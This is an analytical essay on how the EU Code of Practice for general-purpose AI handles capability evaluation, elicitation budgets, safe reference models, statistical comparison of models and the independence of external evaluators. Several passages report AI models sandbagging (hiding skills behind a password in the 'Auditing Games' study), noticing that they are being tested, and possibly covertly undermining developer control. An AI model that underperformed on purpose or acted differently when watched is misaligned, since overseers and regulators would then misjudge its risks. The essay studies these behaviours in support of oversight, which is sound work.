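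The 2026 system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that the measurement is still unsettled. *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's card of May 2026, notes that the model mentioned being tested more often than Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos had. Results from Petri, an automated auditing tool, pointed the other way, and Anthropic seemed confident that the Petri result was wrong. Anthropic may be right, but a supervisor who received only one of the two measures would not know that they disagreed. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. That finding is only as strong as the evidence that the model did not behave differently under test.

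Evaluators need separate checks for underperformance. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of its check on that model in February 2026. Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability evaluations, including some from unfinished versions of the model, and had a model grade them for sandbagging and refusals. As Mowshowitz summarises Anthropic's view, a model that was holding back might not always mention it, but would be unlikely to never mention it. He doubts that this will continue to hold. Statistically, finding no cases in 1,000 transcripts would limit the rate to about 0.3%, but only for sandbagging that the model writes about and the grader recognises.

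Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the detection methods. A red team prepared five models, two of which concealed skills in certain tests. A password in the prompt made these two show their full ability, so the researchers knew the right answer. A blue team without the password had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, varying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models.

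In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task was enough to bring out the full performance of both sandbaggers. But the harmless models sometimes improved too, so the team could not identify a sandbagger by its improvement, and it still classified only two of the five models correctly.

This result is more useful to a provider under the Code than it was to the blue team. Appendix 3.2 requires the provider to minimise the risk that deception distorts the test, and the provider can do that without deciding whether a model is deceptive. If training on one example raises the score, the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do, whether the model was hiding the skill or lacked practice.

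The researchers built both sandbaggers from one base model and used tests with clear correct answers, so their results may not hold for other models or tests. They also warn that skills locked in this way may be easier to recover than those a model conceals for reasons of its own. Training on demonstrations of other tasks did not work, so the provider needs a correct demonstration of the dangerous task itself, which may not exist or may be too hazardous to write.

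### What developers have disclosed

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared the published documents of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. Three of them reported relevant techniques. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic described flexible token limits in cyber tests, five attempts in a long-form virology test and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, versions of the model that do not refuse requests. OpenAI reported 12 attempts per cyber challenge for GPT-5. It also said it had used scaffolding, prompting and custom training where relevant, but did not specify in which tests. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported 10 to 50 attempts in cyber tests and, for tests of machine-learning research, either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, which is about 32 hours in both cases.

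These attempt counts make the companies' scores hard to compare. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any independent attempt would pass 41% of tasks with Anthropic's five tries, 72% with OpenAI's 12 and more than 99% with Google DeepMind's upper figure of 50.

For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the entry was "Not Mentioned". Of these, xAI has signed the safety chapter, so the omission matters most in its case. But the indicator measures what companies publish, and the AI Office may know more because the Code requires them to report to it. A company can also get a full entry by naming techniques it applied half-heartedly.

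*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) grades companies' plans, partly on whether each framework justifies its elicitation methods as comprehensive enough to match potential threat actors. One framework scored 75% on this point. It tied the elicitation effort to the resources of the actors in its threat models and listed techniques such as fine-tuning and multi-agent set-ups, but lost marks because it did not specify those resources or how much compute the fine-tuning would use. A supervisor applying the misuse floor would need these details to tell whether the effort matched the actor.

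### Bounding what the test may have missed

However hard evaluators try, someone may later find a better prompt or scaffold, so a provider cannot prove that the model has no further ability, even if it can show that it made a serious effort. It can estimate how much ability its tests might have missed and consider whether that much more would change its decision to release the model.

An evaluation report should at least state the limits under which the model was tested. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget" in one section of its *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), six days after publishing it. Readers would interpret the same score very differently under each description. In AISI's tests on two programming benchmarks, raising the token budget from one million to ten million improved performance by about 25%.

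Plotting the score against the budget is more informative than reporting a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether more compute still lets the model solve harder tasks. A flat curve is better evidence that the model has reached its limit, but caps on the number of steps, timeouts or poor memory management can also flatten it. The provider should therefore show that the curve also levels off with a different scaffold.

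Providers could also use the method of Taylor and colleagues to test their own evaluators. One team would train a model to hide a known skill, and the evaluation team, without being told, would apply its usual techniques. If the evaluators recovered only half of the hidden performance, the provider would have reason to distrust its low scores on other models. This is the only check on this list in which someone knows the model's true ability. A single provider's result would still be rough, as it was for Taylor and colleagues, who could not estimate detection rates from ten models and one blue team.

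Outside attempts at elicitation help because other people try different methods. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside group's harness that let the model write and run code. The model built its own software tools for each game, including a maze solver. An outside evaluator who reuses the provider's scaffold and prompts is much less likely to find anything the provider missed.

Any remaining uncertainty belongs in the safety margin under Measure 4.1. The measure gives no formula, but a curve of success rate against token budget can supply a starting point. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Its example is a model that might go from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 5.4 points per doubling. An attacker who could afford 400 million tokens would have three more doublings, which would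 raise the rate to about 46% if the pattern continued. A provider with a risk tier at 40% therefore could not rely on the 30% score. The margin also has to hold for as long as the model is on sale. If the price of tokens halves in that time, the same attacker gets another doubling for the same money.

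## Comparing methods with the state of the art, and new models with earlier ones

Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art". A supervisor cannot check this from the provider's tests alone, because the standard depends on what other testers can do. Comparison is also needed when a provider claims lighter duties for a new model by arguing that it is no riskier than an earlier one. The supervisor then has to judge whether the tests could have revealed a difference between the two models.

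### Best practice, state of the art and appropriate

The glossary of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best ones at a given time. "State of the art" is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". "More innovative" methods go beyond the state of the art. A method from any of these three levels is "appropriate" if it is suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk.

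Providers therefore set best practice themselves, and there are few of them. If they all give a model five attempts at each cyber task, five attempts is best practice, and no provider can cite the others to show that five attempts is state of the art. Taken literally, the definition means that if every provider adopted the most advanced method in existence, that method would become best practice and stop counting as state of the art. A supervisor can avoid this odd result because recital (i) calls for interpretation in light of the chapter's purpose.

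The Code is less clear on whether a provider may ever use a weaker method. Recital (a) leaves room for a less advanced method if it is enough to rule out the systemic risk conclusively, but Measure 3.2 contains no such exception. The difference is small in practice, because a low score on an old test may only reflect poor elicitation and so rarely rules out a risk conclusively.

Recital (f), however, gives providers some freedom. If a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety with a more efficient method, that method should count as an advance in the state of the art. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, welcomed this kind of flexibility. He expected the AI Office to update the meaning of "state of the art" from time to time, so that the requirements would change with the technology. Flexibility also leaves providers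 less sure of what the AI Office will expect, and it requires the AI Office to follow the research closely.

### Building a yardstick for cyber offence

A checker has to establish the state of the art separately for each risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers that draws mainly on the Code, is a convenient starting point because it lists published tests by risk. It lists two for cyber offence: Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, and CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit real weaknesses in web applications. It lists ten methods for loss of control but only two studies for harmful manipulation, and leaves the risk tier for manipulation blank. In a field this young, a provider can meet the state of the art with a fairly poor method, so its safety margin should be wider.

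The next step is to compare the published tests with what institutes do. AISI had already moved from capture-the-flag challenges to simulated networks, and it tests with large token budgets. A provider that relied on Cybench and a small token budget in 2026 would therefore be behind the state of the art in both its choice of test and its elicitation, even though METR listed Cybench only a year earlier.

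A method is not state of the art just because a recent paper includes it. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) still lists GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions) and HumanEval (short programming tasks) as primary benchmarks. The framework covers trustworthiness in general rather than catastrophic risk, and it has a strict rule that voids any benchmark whose contamination measure reaches 0.40. But a provider could not defend HumanEval as a test of cyber offence by citing this September 2026 paper.

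Other providers' reports show what comparable companies can do. A checker can look up how many attempts they allow the model, which tools they give it and whether they train it for the test. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) makes part of this work easier by sorting public benchmark results by systemic risk, showing the sources behind each score and letting users change how it combines the scores. But it covers only public evidence, and the benchmark questions may have leaked into training data.

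Formal standards have helped less so far. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) argues that evaluation methods are advancing faster than the standards that would make their results comparable. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are working mainly on high-risk AI systems, not general-purpose models, and aim to publish by late 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science planned best-practice documents for 2026. The Commission's research arm has contributed six studies. Their subjects include the role of safety benchmarks in evaluating systemic risk, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

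Even a good standard would probably record best practice, since committees tend to agree on methods their members already use. Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act calls for "standardised protocols" that also reflect the state of the art, but few protocols are likely to remain both standardised and state of the art for long.

### Who can see the forefront

Outside researchers can read papers and public system cards. A provider knows its own methods in detail but sees only what its rivals publish. The AI Office is best placed to compare methods, because signatories must tell it how they ran and scored their evaluations and how they elicited model capabilities. It could compare the cyber sections of several Model Reports and find, for example, that one company used twenty times the token budget of another. Christoph recommends a shared reporting template covering the model version, evaluators' access,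 elicitation methods and statistical tests, which would make such comparisons much quicker.

Because of confidentiality, the AI Office cannot simply pass one company's technique on to another, although it could publish a general expectation, such as a minimum token budget. The glossary does not specify whether the "forefront" includes unpublished work. It would be unfair to fault a provider for not using a method that exists only in a rival's confidential report, but reasonable to expect the provider to know the public literature and the methods its own research teams use.

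Under Measure 10.1, the signatory must record its reasons for choosing a method, but it does not have to keep them in one place and may compile them when the AI Office asks. This saves paperwork but also lets a signatory write its reasons afterwards, so a supervisor should ask for dated originals, such as planning notes and pilot results.

A useful record for a cyber test would list the alternatives the team considered, why it rejected them, and when it last searched for better methods. Noting that the method is "widely used in the industry" would show only that it is best practice, not that it is state of the art.

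### Tests that stop measuring

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how quickly a test can stop being useful. Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025 with 50 problems, of which the best model solved about 5%. It later found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and in June 2026 it released a corrected version with 43 problems in this tier. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the new version in September and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

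The two scores come from different sets of problems, so they are not exactly comparable, but errors in the original set explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a model that solved 5% of all of them would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

FrontierMath does not measure a dangerous skill, but tests that do can saturate in the same way. A model that scores 98% on a test of cyber skills probably has those skills, so the result is still useful, but the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. If both models score 98%, they look equal even if one can do far more. A provider may then use the equal scores to claim lighter duties under the Code.

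METR's time horizons have reached a similar limit. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A provider that sets its next risk tier at a time horizon of 40 hours therefore cannot use these tasks to show that its model is below that tier, although Measure 4.1 requires the tier to be measurable. It would need longer tasks, which take more time to write and test on people.

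Tiers become outdated, as tests do. In August 2025, METR suggested a cyber offence tier at which a model solves, half the time, challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. AISI's results with large token budgets suggest that the strongest models have since passed that tier, so a signatory that had adopted it would probably need a higher one now.

### When better methods reopen an assessment

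Measure 7.6 lists material improvements in evaluation methods as a ground for updating the Model Report, along with events that undermine external validity. Like the other grounds, such improvements count only if they weaken the provider's case for accepting the risk.

A new method therefore does not call every earlier assessment into question. Suppose a provider tested a model's cyber skills with a small token budget and placed it below the next risk tier. AISI's finding that models complete much longer tasks with larger budgets would put that conclusion in doubt, even though the provider's model had not changed. But a provider whose model failed the simplest steps of an attack, even with hints and a large budget, could reasonably keep its assessment.

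This trigger matters most for models that do not change. The six-monthly update does not apply to them, so better methods, new uses and serious incidents are among the few things that can force a new assessment. A supervisor should ask who at the provider follows the literature on each risk and how often. A provider has little excuse for delay when a new method is publicly known and cheap to run, because it could try the method on a few old tasks within days and see whether the scores change.

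### Safe reference models

Appendix 2 of the Code reduces the duties for a "similarly safe or safer model". Campos gives the example of Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If a company trains the three together and can show that Opus, the most capable, is safe, it should not have to spend as much effort on the two smaller models, provided they have similar safeguards.

The provider first needs a safe reference model. This model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full assessment, with an acceptable result and a Model Report submitted to the AI Office. The provider must also know the model well, including its architecture, abilities and safeguards, and there must be no other reason to think that its risk is unacceptable.

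The Code assumes that a provider knows its own models well enough to judge whether they can serve as a safe reference. For a rival's model, the provider would need everything necessary for a full assessment, including the model's parameters, so it can seldom use one this way. The exemption therefore differs from the "marginal-risk" clauses covered in CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), which depend on comparisons with rivals.

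The date rule lets some models, such as Claude Opus 4, serve as references even though they never went through the Code's assessment. METR notes that the developer of Claude Opus 4 added safeguards as a precaution because the model might have reached a threshold for biological risk. A provider could argue that the model is still a safe reference because those safeguards work, but that argument would cover only new models with equally strong safeguards.

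The new model must meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The provider does not foresee any materially different risk scenario.
- On relevant, state-of-the-art, "light-weight" benchmarks, the new model's scores are all lower than or equal to the reference's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The provider knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to think that the risk has increased.

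The status applies to one risk at a time, so a model may qualify for biological weapons but not for cyber offence.

| Duty | Effect of the status |
|---|---|
| Provider's own evaluations under Appendix 3 | Remains |
| Model Report | Remains, and must justify both the choice of reference and the claim of similarity |
| Independent external evaluation before release | Lifted for that risk |
| Access for independent external evaluators after release | Lifted for that risk |
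| Updated Model Report every six months | Lifted if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Published summary of the Model Report | Lifted |

METR's template goes further and allows "lighter-touch" evaluations for models that qualify. The Code mentions "reductions" in passing, but its measures that refer to qualifying models do not exempt providers from running their own tests, so a signatory that copied this part of the template would take a legal risk.

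A model can lose its status as a safe reference, for example after a serious incident or when a better method reveals abilities that earlier tests missed. The provider then has six months to find another safe reference or complete the work it had skipped for every model that relied on the old one. Those models can stay on the market in the meantime if their own risk is still acceptable.

### A three-point difference on 300 questions

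Suppose the reference model answers 60% of a 300-question benchmark correctly and the new model 63%. The standard error of the difference is √[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.63 × 0.37) / 300], or about 4.0 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from about minus 5 to plus 11 points, so the new model may be slightly worse than the reference or considerably better.

"Within a negligible margin of error" could mean that the new model passes unless it scores significantly higher. On this reading the three-point rise is acceptable, but a poor test makes it easier to pass. With only 50 questions, a new model could score 76% against 60% and still pass. Even with 300 questions, the test would detect a true rise of three points only about 11% of the time.

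Under the opposite reading, a new model may not score higher than the reference on any benchmark. A new model exactly as capable as the reference would then often fail by chance. On five independent benchmarks, ignoring ties, it would score higher on at least one about 97% of the time.

A better reading puts the burden on the provider by requiring the whole interval to lie below a limit fixed in advance, as in a trial that finds no effect. If the limit were 5 points, the example would fail because the interval reaches 11. Appendix 2 supports this reading. It requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors, so uncertainty should count against the exemption. It also requires the provider to run the benchmarks under Measure 3.2, which brings in Appendix 3's standards for sample size and statistical power.

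A benchmark used to exempt a model from external evaluation must therefore be more reliable than the "lighter-touch" tests used during development, even if it costs little to run. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) notes that those tests only help determine when a provider needs more extensive ones.

The objection to a strict limit is that it requires many test questions. If the two models were equally good, a provider would need about 1,500 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is below 5 points, and about 9,400 to have the same chance of showing that it is below 2 points. Few tests of dangerous skills have that many questions.

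A provider can use fewer questions if it compares the models question by question. In the example, the new model answered nine more questions correctly than the reference. Suppose it correctly answered 30 that the reference got wrong, and the reference correctly answered 21 that the new model got wrong. The interval would then shrink to about minus 2 to plus 8 points. At that rate of disagreement, the provider would need about 3,300 questions for the 2-point limit instead of 9,400. A supervisor should therefore ask for both models' results on each question, and for evidence that both had the same tools and number of attempts.

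The Code also allows providers to disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. This is a separate argument that statistics cannot settle. A provider relying on it would have to explain what the extra questions measure and why an attacker would gain nothing important from a model that can answer them.

### Small steps across releases

The larger worry is that small increases add up. The table continues the example with four releases, each three points better than the last. Its 95% intervals are for the difference in percentage points and assume that the two sets of answers are independent.

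| Release | Score | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | −5 to +11 | −5 to +11 |
| 2 | 66% | −5 to +11 | −2 to +14 |
| 3 | 69% | −4 to +10 | +1 to +17 |
| 4 | 72% | −4 to +10 | +4 to +20 |

If the provider compares each release with the one before, it never finds a significant difference, but if it keeps comparing with the original reference model, the third release is clearly better and the exemption ends with that release.

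When models are released frequently, a supervisor may often have to decide which earlier model is the right comparison for a new one. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page documents GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra system card and lists an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna dated 29 October 2026. An addendum may contain a complete set of new tests, and the list does not show that OpenAI relied on Appendix 2.

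The Code's main safeguard is its definition of a safe reference model. For models released since July 2025, the reference must have completed the full assessment. The rule on lost references also requires a provider to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment. This implies that an exempted model has not completed the full assessment and so cannot become a reference. A provider could argue that an exempted model has completed everything the Code required. The Code does not explicitly forbid chains of exempted models, and the AI Office could settle the point with one sentence of guidance.

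Other rules limit the damage if a chain does form. The risk tiers do not depend on the reference model, so a model that reaches a higher tier needs the mitigations for that tier, however small the last step was. The provider also may not use the exemption if it knows of a difference that could materially increase the risk, even if the benchmark scores are equal. Both safeguards depend on the provider's own tests and judgement, because the exemption removes the outside evaluators who might have caught an error. A supervisor can partly make up for this by asking providers that claim the exemption to also compare, in each Model Report, the new model's scores with those of the last model that outsiders tested.

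## Who ran the evaluation, inside and outside the company

A model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one is exempt from outside evaluation, but the provider must still test it with a competent and well-equipped team. Appendix 3.4 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets the requirements for evaluation teams. Appendix 3.5 entitles outside evaluators to the same access, time and resources.

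### The team, its access and its time

A team must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk being evaluated. The Code gives three indicative qualifications, any of which can show either kind of competence. The first is a doctorate, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience. The second is having developed a published evaluation method for the risk that is peer-reviewed or widely used. The third is three years of work in a directly relevant field, with some allowance for fields too young for that. The mix of people matters more than any one credential, since four virologists with doctorates could all qualify and still not notice that their trial is too small to detect an effect.

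The provider must give the team adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers) and the version with the fewest safeguards. Some companies keep a "helpful-only" version for this purpose, which has no training to refuse harmful requests. Access can also extend to the model's internals:

- activations, the values the model computes as it processes a text
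- gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output
- logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token

The provider must weigh the security risks of giving evaluators access to the model and protect the model accordingly. It must also give them information appropriate to the risk and the evaluation method, such as the system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and earlier results.

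The team also needs engineers, other staff and a computing budget that allows for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs. Money is seldom the obstacle for a large company. Suppose a team wants ten runs of each of 100 cyber tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per run. At the average of about $10 per run that AISI reported for its own cyber tasks, the runs would cost about $10,000. A cap on usage could hinder the team more than a small budget. The runs could use up to 50 billion tokens, which could take 50 days under a cap of one billion tokens a day.

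The Code is unusually concrete about time, giving "at least 20 business days" as an appropriate period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. That period has to cover designing or adapting the test, debugging it, running it and analysing the results. METR usually needs one to two weeks just to run its existing time-horizon tasks on a new model, so 20 business days is tolerable for an established test but short for a new one. In the novice laboratory trial, participants worked for eight weeks, or 40 business days, before anyone could analyse the results.

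### Why these inputs are easier to check

A supervisor can verify most of Appendix 3.4 from ordinary business records. CVs show the team's qualifications, access logs show which version of the model the team used and when, and invoices show the computing budget. The supervisor does not need to re-run a test or judge whether a virology quiz predicts performance in a laboratory. A provider would also find it hard to dispute a finding that its team had access to the model for six days.

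However, qualified people with enough time and access can still choose the wrong test or reach the wrong result. Engineers had reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit still found 82 faulty ones. The blue team that searched for sandbagging models had ample time and access, but wrongly flagged the harmless ones.

The records are therefore more useful for rejecting an evaluation than for accepting one. A low score on a biology test means little if the team had access only to the public version of the model, with its refusals in place, however qualified the team was. Even when the team had everything the appendix lists, the supervisor still has to examine the test itself.

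### Outside evaluators before release

Appendix 3.5 requires both the provider's own team and independent external evaluators to test the model. This applies to each risk separately, so a security firm that attacks simulated networks cannot also evaluate the risk from biological weapons unless it has expertise in that area. To be adequately qualified, an evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk, skill and experience in evaluating models, and appropriate information security. It must also agree to protect any confidential information it needs.

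The provider may not undermine the evaluation by storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of test runs without the evaluator's express permission. This keeps the evaluator's questions secret, but it also prevents the provider's engineers from checking the records for software bugs or accidental refusals. Evaluators therefore need enough engineering support to find such faults themselves, or they have to share selected transcripts.

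A provider can go without an independent external evaluation if its model qualifies as a similarly safe or safer model. It can also do so if it fails to appoint a qualified independent evaluator despite searching early (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) and promptly notifying any evaluators it has identified. In that second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

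A call of that length followed by the standard testing period takes 40 business days, or eight weeks, even if the provider chooses an evaluator and signs a contract immediately. A provider that starts looking a month before release has therefore not searched early enough to fit in both.

### Free access after release

Once the model is on the market, Measure 3.5 separately requires the provider to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate free access to support its monitoring. They must have access to the marketed version that is most capable with respect to the risk in question, its chains of thought if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Models that qualify as similarly safe are again exempt. The provider can offer access through an online interface, on its premises or on hardware it supplies, and must publish its criteria for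 selecting applicants.

The measure also protects the evaluators. The provider may not train on their test data without express permission and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for their testing or for publishing what they find. To keep this protection, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- intentionally access, modify or use confidential user data in violation of EU law
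- deliberately use their access in ways that seriously endanger the public
- use their findings as a threat

They must also follow the provider's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure may not let the provider delay publication by more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent publication rule, so an evaluator who tests the model before release, when a warning would matter most, has only the rights in its contract. The protection from retaliation also does not cover the provider's employees. A separate passage of the Code advises against retaliating against staff who inform the authorities about systemic risks, but it does not mention staff who talk to outside evaluators.

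### What developers reported in 2025

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed eight developers against Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, using their published documents and survey answers. It found no relevant information for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The table gives its findings for the other five.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Fullest access reported | Longest continuous access | Publication by testers |
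|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions | Not stated | After company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organisations | Helpful-only or base version | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Prior approval needed for pre-release work |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | Ordinary model with safety filters off | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Company wrote the reports |
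| xAI, Grok-4 | Unnamed | Helpful-only or base version | Over 5 weeks | After company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese state research academy | Helpful-only or base version | Not stated | Without approval after release |

OpenAI gave its testers at most three weeks, or 15 business days, which is less than the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations. Google DeepMind's longest testing period was roughly 16 to 25 business days, so it may or may not have met that benchmark. Other testers probably had less time. No entry mentions access to activations or gradients.

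The risks covered also varied. OpenAI's nine testers covered biological and chemical risk, cyber attacks, deception and the automation of AI research. Both of Anthropic's named testers looked at misalignment, which bears on loss of control, and the entry lists no outside test for biological weapons or cyber offence. The institute did not rule out that such tests took place, but a supervisor reading the same documents would have to ask whether any did.

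Google DeepMind's arrangement fits the Code least well. The outside testers chose their own methods, but the company's experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports, so the conclusions were the company's. The outside testers for both Google DeepMind and xAI were anonymous, so outsiders cannot check their independence or qualifications.

Outside testers continued to evaluate leading models in 2026. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR based part of its conclusion on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, so even an outside evaluation can depend on the provider's own measurements.

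### The embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Critics had long argued that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that severe loss-of-control risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

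Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. The table gives the main terms.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and practices | Six people with access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture off limits |
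| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope; approval needed to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; agreed claims, models and periods |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
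| Transluce at OpenAI | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analyse models' internal workings during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Anthropic's terms for METR come closest to the pledge. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question them in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

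OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access, which includes raw chains of thought and at least one internal-only model, is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors cannot see the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

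In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Either way, other employees may now hesitate to speak to outside evaluators.

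Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. That seems fair. The programme is still a clear improvement on 2025, when GPT-5's testers mostly got early versions of the model through an interface. Assessors can now receive training data, source code, monitoring records and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

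These arrangements would satisfy only part of Appendix 3.5. OpenAI's four assessors mainly examine alignment and monitoring, which concern loss of control, so the company still needs outside tests for weapons, cyber offence and manipulation. SecureBio's review of a chapter in Anthropic's risk report is useful, but it does not meet the appendix's requirement that outsiders conduct evaluations themselves.

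### Independence on paper and in contracts

The Code's glossary defines an independent external evaluator as a person or organisation with no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the provider, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also be free from the provider's control in reaching its conclusions, with protections that include contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies.

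A fee does not by itself make an evaluator dependent on a provider. Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, and a tester with many clients could lose one without much harm. An organisation that earns most of its income from one provider could not. The Code does not set a share of income above which an evaluator counts as dependent. To judge this, a supervisor would need the evaluator's accounts as well as its contract. Transluce avoids the problem in its pilot by accepting no payment beyond computing costs, devices and workspace.

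Accenture, the consulting company, is also an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, which funds the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it could probably lose Anthropic's fees without difficulty, so it might pass a test of financial dependence and still have a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

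Ownership poses a similar problem. One of GPT-5's nine outside testers was the red team of Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI. Microsoft gains if OpenAI's models do well, even though it doesn't depend on OpenAI as a small contractor would. A supervisor should therefore read the requirement for suitable conflict-of-interest policies as covering investments too. Apollo Research removes staff with a financial interest in an organisation from its evaluation of that organisation.

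A small nonprofit may also depend on the provider for access to the systems it studies. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027, and Apollo's pilot builds on earlier joint research with OpenAI. Long relationships make evaluators better at the work, because they learn how a company's systems fail, but they also give evaluators more to lose from a harsh report. Embedding makes independence harder still, since the evaluators work in the provider's offices on its equipment, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff in advance. A strict reading of the ban on operational dependence could exclude the evaluators with the deepest access.

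Confidentiality is compatible with independence, since the Code itself requires evaluators to protect secrets, but it becomes a problem when the provider decides what is secret. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing one employee's mistake as fact. It also gives OpenAI some control over the most awkward findings, although Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions.

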